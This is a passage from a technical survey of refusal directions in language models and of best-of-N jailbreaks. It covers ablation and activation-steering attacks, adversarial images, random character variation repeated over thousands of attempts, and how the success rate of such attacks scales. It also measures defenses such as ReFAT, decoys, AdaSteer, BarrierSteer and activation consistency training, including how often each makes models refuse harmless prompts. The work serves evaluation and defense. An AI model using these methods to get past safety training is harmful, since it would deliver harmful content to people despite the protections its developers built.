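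Ablating a single direction is enough to switch refusal off, and more than one direction works. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for cones of directions that control refusal. A cone is the set of all combinations $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k$ of perpendicular vectors $b_i$ with no negative $\lambda_i$. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it, ablated them, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

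*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) divides refusals into 11 categories and computes a direction for each. The categories include refusals for safety, for lack of ability, and for requests that are too vague. The directions differ, and those for safety and content policy lie closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and ablation leaves other components of refusal in place. The paper attributes these results to a core set of internal features that the categories share, with extra features that shape the style of each refusal.

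If a model has several representations of refusal, a defender might be able to train it to use the others when an attack suppresses one. But a defense that protects or strengthens only one of them leaves the others open to attack.

### Deleting the direction and weakening it with a prompt

To perform directional ablation, an attacker has to edit the model's weights or run code that changes its activations between layers. A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can do neither. But prompts also affect activations, so the customer can indirectly reduce activation along the refusal direction by finding wording that makes the model represent a harmful request as less harmful.

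Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, tested whether jailbreaks work by shifting activations against the refusal direction. They attacked three models with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written jailbreaks, using 400 HarmBench requests. For the prompts that succeeded, they computed how the attack shifted the average activation from that of the plain request. For all four attacks, the shift aligned with the opposite of the refusal direction far more closely than chance would explain, at nearly every layer.

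Their second experiment tested for causation by rerunning the successful jailbreaks with the component along $\hat r$ reset to its average value for the plain requests. Most of the attacks then stopped working, including PAIR. PAIR needs only the text of the model's replies, so an attacker can evidently weaken the refusal direction without knowing that it exists.

Chen, Dong and Xie (2026), in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, turned an attack on a model's activations into an image input. They steered a circuit-breaker model that accepts images until it complied with harmful requests, recorded its activations, and used gradients to build an image that reproduced them. They then gave the model the image without steering, and two judges scored its answers to 200 new harmful requests at 0.81 and 0.92 for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker needs white-box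 access to build such an image but not to send it. The same attack is harder with text, because an attacker can't adjust discrete tokens by small amounts.

### Training with the direction removed

If jailbreaks weaken the refusal direction, a developer can prepare the model for that by weakening it during training. This is the idea of Refusal Feature Adversarial Training, or ReFAT, which Yu and colleagues propose. In each training batch, they estimate the direction afresh from randomly chosen harmful and harmless prompts. They then ablate it while the model reads a harmful request, and train the model to refuse anyway. The ablation has an extra term:

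$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\,\hat r^\top h + \bar r_{\text{safe}},$$

where $\bar r_{\text{safe}}$ is the average projection of harmless prompts onto the direction. A harmful request therefore gets the value a harmless one would typically have. Setting the component to zero had damaged the model's output in small early experiments, perhaps because activations for harmless prompts don't center on zero.

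The harmless average fixes the size of the disturbance, so ReFAT has no separate strength setting. ReFAT applies the disturbance only during training, and the finished model runs normally. Latent adversarial training has a similar aim but searches for the worst disturbance at each step. Yu and colleagues argue that ablation approximates this worst case with a fraction of the compute.

### Decoys, and a comparison of trained defenses

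Muhamed and colleagues designed Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO) for models whose weights are public. It makes the refusal direction hard to find. They pick neurons that contribute little to the model's output and rewrite their weights so that each responds to the refusal component of its input, $a$, by adding the vector

$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the residual stream. Here $u$ is a decoy direction at right angles to refusal, $s$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that set the strength, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A harmful prompt has a large positive $a$ and triggers a large decoy, while a negative $a$ triggers almost nothing.

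The difference an attacker then measures between harmful and harmless prompts comes mostly from the decoys. Let $d$ be the attacker's difference in means, and let $P$ project onto the directions that carry refusal. The overlap between $d$ and the refusal directions is $\|Pd\|/\|d\|$. The decoys lengthen $d$ but ideally leave $Pd$ unchanged, so the overlap shrinks and ablation mainly removes the decoys. An automated search sets $s$ and $\beta$ for each model, and gradient descent chooses $u$ by simulating the attack. One such run takes about two minutes on one GPU. The weight edits are permanent, and the decoys respond to every later prompt.

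The same study compares DDO with six trained defenses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacks include two prompt attacks, ordinary directional ablation, a repeated version that estimates and removes a new direction in each of up to eight rounds, and Heretic, a public tool that searches for the best weight edit (here over 200 trials). The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three judges, and the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that each model answered. A dash means the main results give no figure.

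| | Ablated once | Ablated repeatedly, worst round | Heretic | GCG | PAIR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 85.1 | – | 88.7 | 27.7 | 55.1 | 94.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.1 | 75 | 24.0 | 3.8 | 32.1 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 6.8 | – | 82.3 | 8.0 | 34.6 | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 60 | 85.3 | 30.6 | 30.0 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 58 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 98.4 |
| Triplet | 18.1 | – | 0.0* | 0.4 | 39.8 | 98.0 |
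| Triplet, adversarial version | 7.7 | – | 30.0* | 22.2 | 43.6 | 96.8 |
| DDO | 1.8 | 65 | 18.0 | 1.7 | 37.5 | 91.6 |

\* The attack also damaged the model's writing.

Every defense does well against standard ablation, but repeated ablation succeeded more than half the time against all four defenses it was tested on. (DDO's 65% is for a variant with more diverse decoys.) ReFAT's 60% was the second-lowest rate, after RepBend's 58%, but is still high for a model whose training simulates ablation. ReFAT's conversation score also fell from 7.37 to 2.46 after the first round of ablation, so part of its apparent resistance was broken text. Heretic succeeded against ReFAT 85.3% of the time, nearly as often as against an undefended model.

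Muhamed and colleagues compared DDO with four of the trained defenses on five more model families. DDO kept the average success rate of ordinary ablation below 10% on these families, while the trained defenses varied widely by model. With ReFAT, ablation succeeded 8.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 57.6% on Mistral-7B. With circuit breakers, it never succeeded on Yi-1.5-9B but succeeded 77.6% of the time on Qwen3-8B. The comparison favors DDO, however, because they tried three to five configurations of each trained defense per model and 30 of DDO, their own method.

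The PAIR column matters most for an attacker who can only send prompts. All of the defenses reduce PAIR's success rate from 55.1%, but none brings it below 30%. ReFAT has the lowest rate, but it also refuses about 40% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and this over-refusal alone would block some jailbreaks. GCG succeeded slightly more often against ReFAT than against the undefended model, which is odd because ReFAT is meant to counter GCG's effect on activations.

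Muhamed and colleagues attribute PAIR's success to its working through meaning rather than activation geometry. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which resetting the refusal component disabled PAIR's successful prompts. A simpler explanation is that DDO's decoys mislead only attackers who measure activations, and don't stop a prompt from lowering the refusal component. PAIR's success against ReFAT is harder to explain, and may mean that training against one direction at a time leaves other parts of refusal that PAIR can weaken.

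### AdaSteer and its break

Steering at run time needs no retraining, but a fixed push toward refusal is too weak for some jailbreaks and too strong for many harmless prompts. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, vary the push with each prompt. ("Adaptive" in their paper describes the strength of steering, and has nothing to do with adaptive attacks.) They add two vectors to the activations at every layer and token:

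$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_r + \lambda_c v_c.$$

The first vector, $v_r$, points toward refusal. Zhao and colleagues compute it from harmful prompts alone, as the average activation for those the model refused minus the average for those it answered. The second vector counteracts the first on harmless prompts. They take the difference between harmless and harmful prompts that the model answered and project it onto the refusal direction. Both vectors therefore lie along the same line, so the second only helps decide how far to move along it.

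The strengths depend on two measurements of the prompt. $\lambda_r$ increases the further the prompt's activations lie on the compliant side of the refusal direction, and $\lambda_c$ increases the more harmless they look. Zhao and colleagues fit both relationships by recording how much steering it took to change the model's answer to sample prompts, then adjust the settings using a small set of jailbreaks.

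AdaSteer reduced the average success rate of seven existing attacks from between 55% and 70% to between 8% and 14% in tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. With AdaSteer, Llama and Gemma refused fewer harmless prompts, but Qwen refused more, answering 91.1% of them, down from 95.0%. None of the attacks took AdaSteer into account, and the models used greedy decoding.

Chen and colleagues added AdaSteer to their attack study after a peer reviewer urged them to, and reported breaking it. Their attacker can read and change activations but computes no gradients. The attack trains a linear classifier to separate activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones, and steers the model across the boundary. A judge labels the answers as compliant or not, and the attacker uses the newly labeled activations to improve the classifier in the next round. After 20 rounds, the attacker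 steers each layer as far as the most compliant activation seen so far.

On 200 harmful requests, three judges gave average harmfulness scores of 0.65, 0.79 and 0.88 for Llama with AdaSteer, 0.62, 0.73 and 0.82 for Qwen, and 0.50, 0.51 and 0.73 for Gemma. These are average graded scores, not attack success rates, and Chen and colleagues give no scores for the same models without the attack. An older steering attack did about as well on Llama and Qwen but failed on Gemma.

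The result shows that pushing the activations in the opposite direction can overpower AdaSteer's corrections. AdaSteer was not realistic protection for an open model even before this result, because it is code that runs alongside the model, and anyone able to edit the activations could leave it out. Customers of a hosted model can't edit the activations or remove AdaSteer, and neither paper tests whether a prompt can push the activations hard enough to overpower the corrections.

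*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) argues that any defense that decides whether to intervene by comparing activations with a harmless reference will miss an attack whose activations fall inside that reference. This is true almost by definition, so the practical question is how easily an attacker can find such an attack. In the paper's tests of AlphaSteer, a related defense designed to leave harmless activations unchanged, four of five attack types never succeeded in 40 attempts or fewer. The fifth, prefilling, succeeded half the time on Mistral and Llama.

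### BarrierSteer

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, replace the fixed direction with a learned boundary. They train small neural networks to read the activations at layer 20 and give a score $b(h)$, which is positive for safe text and negative for unsafe text. Their method, BarrierSteer, checks this score at each token the model generates. If the score is negative, it makes the smallest change that moves the activations back toward the safe side quickly enough. With one boundary, and with $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ for the change since the last token, the correction works out to

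$$h'_t = h_t + \frac{\max\!\big(0,\; -\nabla b(h_t)^\top v_t - \alpha\, b(h_t)\big)}{\|\nabla b(h_t)\|^2}\,\nabla b(h_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla b$ is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest. It changes from token to token, so BarrierSteer doesn't depend on a single refusal direction. The developer sets $\alpha$, and a higher value requires a faster return to safety and so a larger correction. Tran and colleagues prove that, under local assumptions, the method keeps activations within the learned boundary, but harmful text that the networks score as safe still gets through uncorrected.

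The BarrierSteer evaluation used 80 HarmBench behaviors held out of training. The static results are averages over nine attack methods, all of which also supplied training data. The adaptive test uses a tenth method, which optimizes its prompts against the defended model. All figures are percentages, before and after adding BarrierSteer with $\alpha = 0.01$.

| | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) |
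|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

The four defended models range from 1.6% to 53% under the adaptive attack, although they look equally safe in the static column. The Gemma figure has a standard deviation of 23 points over five training runs, so two developers following the same recipe could get very different protection.

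Tran and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ on Qwen2-1.5B, and here the static test is even less informative.

| $\alpha$ | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 56.8 | 28.0 | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 60.1 | 50.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 76.9 | 37.8 |

The weakest setting stops nearly all static attacks and has almost no side effects, so a developer who tested only against static attacks would choose it. The adaptive attack still succeeds more than half the time at that setting. Reducing its success rate to 2.7% makes the model refuse three quarters of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and lowers its score on a general knowledge test by about a third.

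Even at the weakest setting, this model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 24.9% to about 13%. Other steering methods in the same comparison caused a similar drop, so the problem may be how the team applied steering to this small model rather than BarrierSteer in particular.

### Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training (ACT), an earlier method that Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, adapted to reasoning models in May 2026, doesn't use a refusal direction but ends up creating something like one. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. ACT trains them on pairs of prompts, each consisting of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that disguises it. The two usually share no wording, but both end with the same few formatting tokens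 that mark the start of the model's turn, typically about six. ACT compares activations at those tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{t} \big\|\tilde h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{jailbreak}}) - h_{\ell,t}(x_{\text{plain}})\big\|^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ comes from the model in training and $h$ from a frozen copy of the original. The sum covers every layer. Reducing this loss makes the jailbreak look, inside the model, like the request it disguises, which the original model would usually refuse. A similar loss on ordinary prompts limits side effects, and its weight is the main control on how strongly the training favors safety. Nothing extra happens at run time.

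Shah and colleagues trained five models on about 100 jailbreak pairs each. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. Each attacker trained on 15 harmful behaviors, with access to the target's replies and a judge's scores but not the target's internals. It then made 40 attempts at each of 85 new behaviors, in eight sessions of five rounds, revising its prompt after each failure. A behavior counted as broken if any of the 40 attempts succeeded. The adaptive figures below also include the training behaviors, and all figures are attack success rates in percent.

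| | Static: no defense | Static: ACT | Adaptive: no defense | Adaptive: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 4.5 | 94 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 0.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 2.4 | 100 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 11.2 | 88 | 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 1.0 | 97 | 0 |

These are the best adaptive results of any defense in this family, and a customer could run the attack used to test it. Training the same models to reproduce the original's text instead of its activations gave worse results on four of the five. On Qwen3-8B, the adaptive attack succeeded 30% of the time against that version. ACT lowered MMLU scores by 3 to 8 points. It was much weaker against prompt injection, where an attacker with eight tries per task succeeded on 37% to 96% of tasks, depending on the model.

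Shah and colleagues then averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations and used it as a steering direction. On the two Qwen models, adding this direction to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply again. The effect was partial on the other three models. With ACT, whether the model refuses also seems to be determined before it starts reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with one that argued for complying, ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time.

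### What the tests leave out

None of these evaluations of ReFAT, DDO, AdaSteer, BarrierSteer or ACT includes a best-of-N attack, though the 40 attempts against ACT come closest. *CounterSteer* (2026) tests a steering defense for prompt injection by searching over 48 framings per sample, but with only 18 samples per attack class. The defense held against attempts to hijack an agent's tools and was weaker against attempts to manipulate parameters.

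A defense with a perfect score over 40 attempts can still fail against brute force. Qwen3-8B's zero success rate comes from 3,400 attempts on new behaviors. If each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, the test would still have recorded no successes about 18% of the time, but an attacker who made 10,000 attempts at a single request would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding. The learned attacker's prompts may also have been too similar to count as 40 independent attempts, and an attacker that almost never succeeds in training has little to learn from.

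## How best-of-N attacks work and why success rises with attempts

For each harmful request, the best-of-N attack that Hughes and colleagues introduced runs a simple loop:

1. Change the surface of the original request at random.
2. Send the changed request to the target model and sample one answer.
3. Have a judge decide whether the answer is harmful.
4. Stop if it is harmful or if this was attempt number N. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

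A request "breaks" if at least one attempt gets a harmful answer. Variants of the request don't depend on earlier replies, so the attacker can send thousands of variants at the same time.

For text, Hughes and colleagues shuffled characters, changed capitalization, and replaced some characters with others. Each variant combines these changes at random but leaves the request understandable to a reader. The loop also works on images and audio. They put requests into images and varied the font, size, color and position of the text, and they varied the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of spoken requests. With 7,200 variants per request, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 56% for images, compared with 87% for text.

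The researchers used GPT-4o with HarmBench's grading instructions to flag harmful answers, then read every flagged answer themselves. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained information relevant to the request, even if incomplete, because someone could misuse a fragment.

Many successful attacks need few attempts. Of the requests that succeeded against Claude and GPT models within 10,000 attempts, 53% to 71% did so within the first 100. For Gemini models, the share was only 22% to 30%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trying 100 variants per request achieved a 41% success rate, compared with 78% for 10,000 variants.

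### What variation and temperature contribute

An attacker could instead send identical text every time and rely on random sampling to produce different answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating requests unchanged succeeded for about half of them, even under the stricter of two ways of judging the answers.

Randomly varying a request usually works much better than resending it unchanged. Hughes and colleagues compared the two approaches at 500 attempts per request. With variation, the success rate was 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 56% and 68% on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates were 3.5 to 22 times as high as those for unchanged requests.

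*Depth, Not Breadth* makes a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no added defense, using 100 requests and 100 attempts at each. Repeating the plain request succeeded on 52 requests, paraphrasing it each time succeeded on 69, and changing its characters at random succeeded on 89.

To see why variation helps, let $p(v)$ be the chance that variant $v$ of a request gets a harmful answer, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p(v)$ over all the variants an attacker might draw. An attacker who draws a new variant each time fails on all $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\bar p)^N$. Another attacker picks one variant at random and repeats it $N$ times. On average, this attacker fails with probability

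$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[(1-p(v))^N\big] \;\ge\; (1-\bar p)^N.$$

The inequality holds because $(1-p)^N$ is convex in $p$. For example, suppose one variant in a hundred always works and the rest never do. A hundred variants drawn independently at random then succeed 63% of the time, while a hundred copies of one random variant succeed 1% of the time. Repeating the plain request also relies on a single wording, and its chances are poor because developers have probably trained the model to refuse that wording in particular.

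Real variants succeed partly because of how they alter the prompt and partly by luck. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had worked once and sent each of them another 100 times at temperature 1. On average, these prompts got a harmful answer 15% of the time from Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of plain requests on a first try, so the successful variants were clearly more effective than plain requests. But they still failed more often than they worked, so luck also played a large part in their first success.

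Setting the sampling temperature to 0 makes a model's answers almost deterministic, but it doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can still vary the prompt at random. At temperature 0, repeating plain requests 500 times gained almost nothing, while randomly varied requests still worked. Compared with temperature 1, the final success rate on text fell by only 0.7 points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from a starting rate of 50%.

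If neither the prompt nor the sampling varies, an experiment repeats one attempt N times. This happened in the flawed experiment from *Depth, Not Breadth*, which sent a fixed prompt to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. To catch this problem, the paper recommends counting the distinct answers to each request and dividing by N. In the corrected experiments, the result was typically between 0.97 and 1. A low result doesn't always mean there was a mistake, because a filter that blocks a prompt may return the same stock refusal every time.

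Hughes and colleagues also looked for patterns in the variants that worked, but found no significant relationship between the kind of change and the content of the request. Models shown lists of successful and failed variants could not describe a difference between them. Developers therefore have no obvious feature to use for filtering out the dangerous variants.

### The success rate after N attempts

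If each attempt at request $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$, averaging the chance of at least one success over $n$ requests gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^N\Big].$$

When $p_i$ is small, $(1-p_i)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np_i}$, so the attacker's chance of success depends on the product $Np_i$. That chance is 63% after $1/p_i$ attempts and 95% after about $3/p_i$. Cutting $p_i$ to a tenth means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success.

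The table shows the formula's results for three hypothetical models. In the first, each attempt at any request has a 1% chance of success. In the second, a defense lowers that chance to 0.1% for every request. In the third, a different defense lowers the chance to zero for half of the requests and leaves it at 1% for the other half.

| | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
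| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1% for every request | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0% for half, 1% for half | 0.5% | 32% | 50% | 50% |

The defense that lowers the chance of success for every request cuts the attack's success rate after 100 attempts from 63% to 10%, but makes almost no difference after 10,000. The other defense does worse until about 700 attempts and better from then on, because the attack's success rate against it can never pass 50%. An evaluation with 100 attempts per request would therefore rank the two defenses in the wrong order for an attacker willing to make 10,000.

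By the same arithmetic, an attacker needs fewer attempts when another technique raises $p_i$. Hughes and colleagues prefixed each request with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The prefix alone had a success rate of 6.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random variation, it reduced the number of variants needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

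On real models, $p_i$ can differ greatly from one request to another. When *Depth, Not Breadth* tested random character changes on Gemma-2-9B with no added defense, 4.28% of all attempts succeeded. Making 100 attempts per request broke 62% of the requests, but would have broken about 99% if every request had had the same 4.28% chance. The model answered the easy requests harmfully many times, which raised the average success rate but not the number of requests broken, while many of the other requests had chances far below 4%.

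Some requests are also hard for nearly every model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by how many attempts each one took to break. The rank correlations between models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Where the power law comes from

When Hughes and colleagues plotted their results, the success rates on most models followed a simple curve,

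$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR@}N) \approx aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted for each model. This is a power law, and it appears as a straight line when both axes have logarithmic scales. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly more attempts pay off. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 imply a $b$ of about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts roughly halve $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$. If the law continued to hold, 100,000 attempts per request would reach about 88%.

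Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed that this is puzzling. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power of $N$. They found that individual requests in the data from Hughes and colleagues did behave this way, and that the slower curve appears only after averaging over requests.

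Their explanation depends on how many requests have a very small $p$. Let $f(p)$ be the density of $p$ across requests. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \int_0^1 e^{-Np} f(p)\,dp.$$

For large $N$, the factor $e^{-Np}$ is close to zero unless $p$ is around $1/N$ or less, so only the hardest requests contribute. Suppose that near zero the density has the form $f(p)\approx Cp^{\,b-1}$. Substituting $u=Np$ then gives

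$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \;\approx\; C\,N^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{\,b-1}e^{-u}\,du \;=\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,N^{-b},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. When ASR is close to 1, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ is almost equal to $1-\mathrm{ASR}$, and the result is the fitted law with $a=C\,\Gamma(b)$.

The exponent therefore describes how $p$ is distributed across requests rather than how the attempts behave. A small $b$ means that many requests have $p$ very close to zero. As $N$ grows, the attack succeeds on the easier requests first and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, which slows progress from exponential to a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the density must behave like $p^{\,b-1}$ near zero if the average follows a power law with exponent $b$.

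Llama 3 8B was an exception, because the success rate of attacks on it rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request in the benchmark succeeded against this model within the allotted attempts. That left no group of extremely hard requests to slow the curve.

### Forecasting from a small test

Making 10,000 attempts at every request is expensive, so evaluators would like to predict the result from fewer. If they have already made at least $N$ attempts, they don't need a model. Given $c$ successes in $n$ recorded attempts at a request, the chance that a random selection of $N$ attempts contains at least one success is

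$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

To predict success rates at larger $N$, Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. On text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

This method gets worse with less data. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) give several statistical reasons in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. An ordinary line fit treats the points along the curve as independent and equally reliable, but they all come from the same attempts, and some are noisier than others. Some data may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only when $N$ is large. In their tests, the line fit sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

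Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a distribution of $p$ to the number of successes on each request. They also spend more of the sampling budget on hard requests by always sampling next from a request with the fewest successes so far. An easy request will probably succeed within a few attempts whether its chance per attempt is 25% or 75%, so measuring that chance precisely is of little use. Their forecasts were the most accurate of the methods they compared on mathematics, coding and jailbreak data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem.

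*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, from January 2026, presents a similar method called SABER. It assumes that the values of $p$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$. For large $N$, this gives

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

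Near zero the Beta density behaves like $p^{\alpha-1}$, so $\alpha$ plays the part of $b$ in the power law. SABER estimates $\alpha$ from $n$ attempts at each request. The version that did best in most tests also uses the success rate already measured at $n$ attempts as a starting point:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if 100 attempts break 80% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.2\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 92%.

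The tests used three attacks, two target models and two judges. SABER's predictions of ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The baseline is weak because it takes the observed success rate on each request as the true $p$, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unbreakable at any number of attempts. It is not the power-law fit that Hughes and colleagues used.

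Some easy cases also lower SABER's average error. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on every request well before 1,000 attempts, and both methods predicted that without error. For random character changes alone, the average error was about 2.8 points for SABER and 19 for the baseline. SABER's largest error was also on character changes, but the forecast was still useful. Using a tenth of the attempts, it predicted 82.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, and the true figure was 88.6%.

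The same experiments show that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. ADV-LLM attacks a model using a second language model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. On GPT-4.1-mini, it had a higher success rate than random character changes when each had one attempt. By 15 attempts, the character changes were ahead, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

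All these forecasts assume that $p$ stays fixed for each request and that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues note that this excludes attacks that revise their prompts in response to earlier replies, such as PAIR and the learned attacker that Shah and colleagues used to test activation consistency training. If an attacker of that kind fails 40 times, the formulas can't be used to predict what would happen after 10,000 attempts.

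### The dispute over large N

Two papers from 2026 disagree about the shape of the success curve at large $N$, which greatly affects how many attempts an attacker needs. Going from 90% of requests broken to 99% takes 100 times as many attempts if the unbroken share follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, but only twice as many if it falls exponentially.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that both patterns occur, depending on the strength of the attack. They sampled many answers to harmful requests, with and without an adversarial string from GCG or AutoDAN. Without a string, success grew according to a power law. With one, the share of unbroken requests on several models fell much faster, in line with

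$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}.$$

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, $\mu$ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have a $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, $\mu$ is zero and only the power law remains. A strong adversarial string can raise $p$ for every request, so that even the safest one has some minimum chance of being jailbroken. The exponential factor then dominates as $N$ grows. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed from the power law under attack, while the stronger GPT-4.5 followed it. According to the paper, the main trends hold for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters.

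Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve was never a true power law, and that the exponential part may come from the size of the benchmark. The argument starts from a model borrowed from physics, in which a harmful answer has to get over a barrier. For variant $v$ of request $i$, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$p_{i,v} = e^{-A_i - H_{i,v}/T}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the request's fixed barrier, $H_{i,v}$ is a random barrier that changes with each variant, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. Five numbers describe a whole model: the average and spread of the fixed barriers, the average and spread of a quantity that sets the typical size of the random barriers, and the correlation between the fixed barriers and that quantity.

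After averaging over variants, each request has an overall barrier $E_i$ and a per-attempt success rate of $e^{-E_i}$. In Biroli's model, $E_i$ roughly follows a bell curve across requests. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than under a Beta distribution or a power law, so the attack speeds up as $N$ grows. The exponent increases roughly in proportion to $\log N$.

In an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. The Beta model could explain part of that rise, because under it the exponent would also start low and climb toward $\alpha$. However, the measured exponent never leveled off, which is better evidence against the model.

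Biroli then fitted the barrier model using 100 variants per request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000 variants. The predictions for two Qwen models were off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The barrier model also did better with stricter judging, where the power law was off by a factor of up to 20. However, the fit used 300 answers to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 answers per request. That is three times as many as the attack it was predicting, so this was a test of the theory rather than a way to forecast with little compute.

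The explanation for the exponential crossover is simpler and doesn't depend on barriers. A benchmark has a limited number of requests, so one of them is the hardest. Call its per-attempt success rate $p_{\min}$. Once $N$ is well past $1/p_{\min}$, nearly all the remaining chance of failure comes from that one request, and the unbroken share is about

$$\frac{(1-p_{\min})^N}{n}.$$

This falls exponentially whatever the distribution of $p$ looked like before. Biroli tested this by computing the curve for random subsets of the 400 requests. The curve turned exponential later for larger subsets, as expected if the benchmark's size is the cause. This explanation also fits the exception that Schaeffer and colleagues found, since no unbroken requests were left for Llama 3 8B.

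The benchmark's finite size may also explain what Halder and colleagues observed. An adversarial string that makes every request easier also raises $p_{\min}$, so a benchmark of fixed size reaches its exponential stage sooner. Their own explanation predicts much the same curve. Keeping the adversarial string and adding many more requests to the benchmark could distinguish the two explanations. If the crossover moved to a larger $N$, the benchmark's size would be responsible, and if it didn't move, the string would have set a real minimum for $p$. Biroli ran the subset test only with random noise, so the question is still open for strong adversarial strings.

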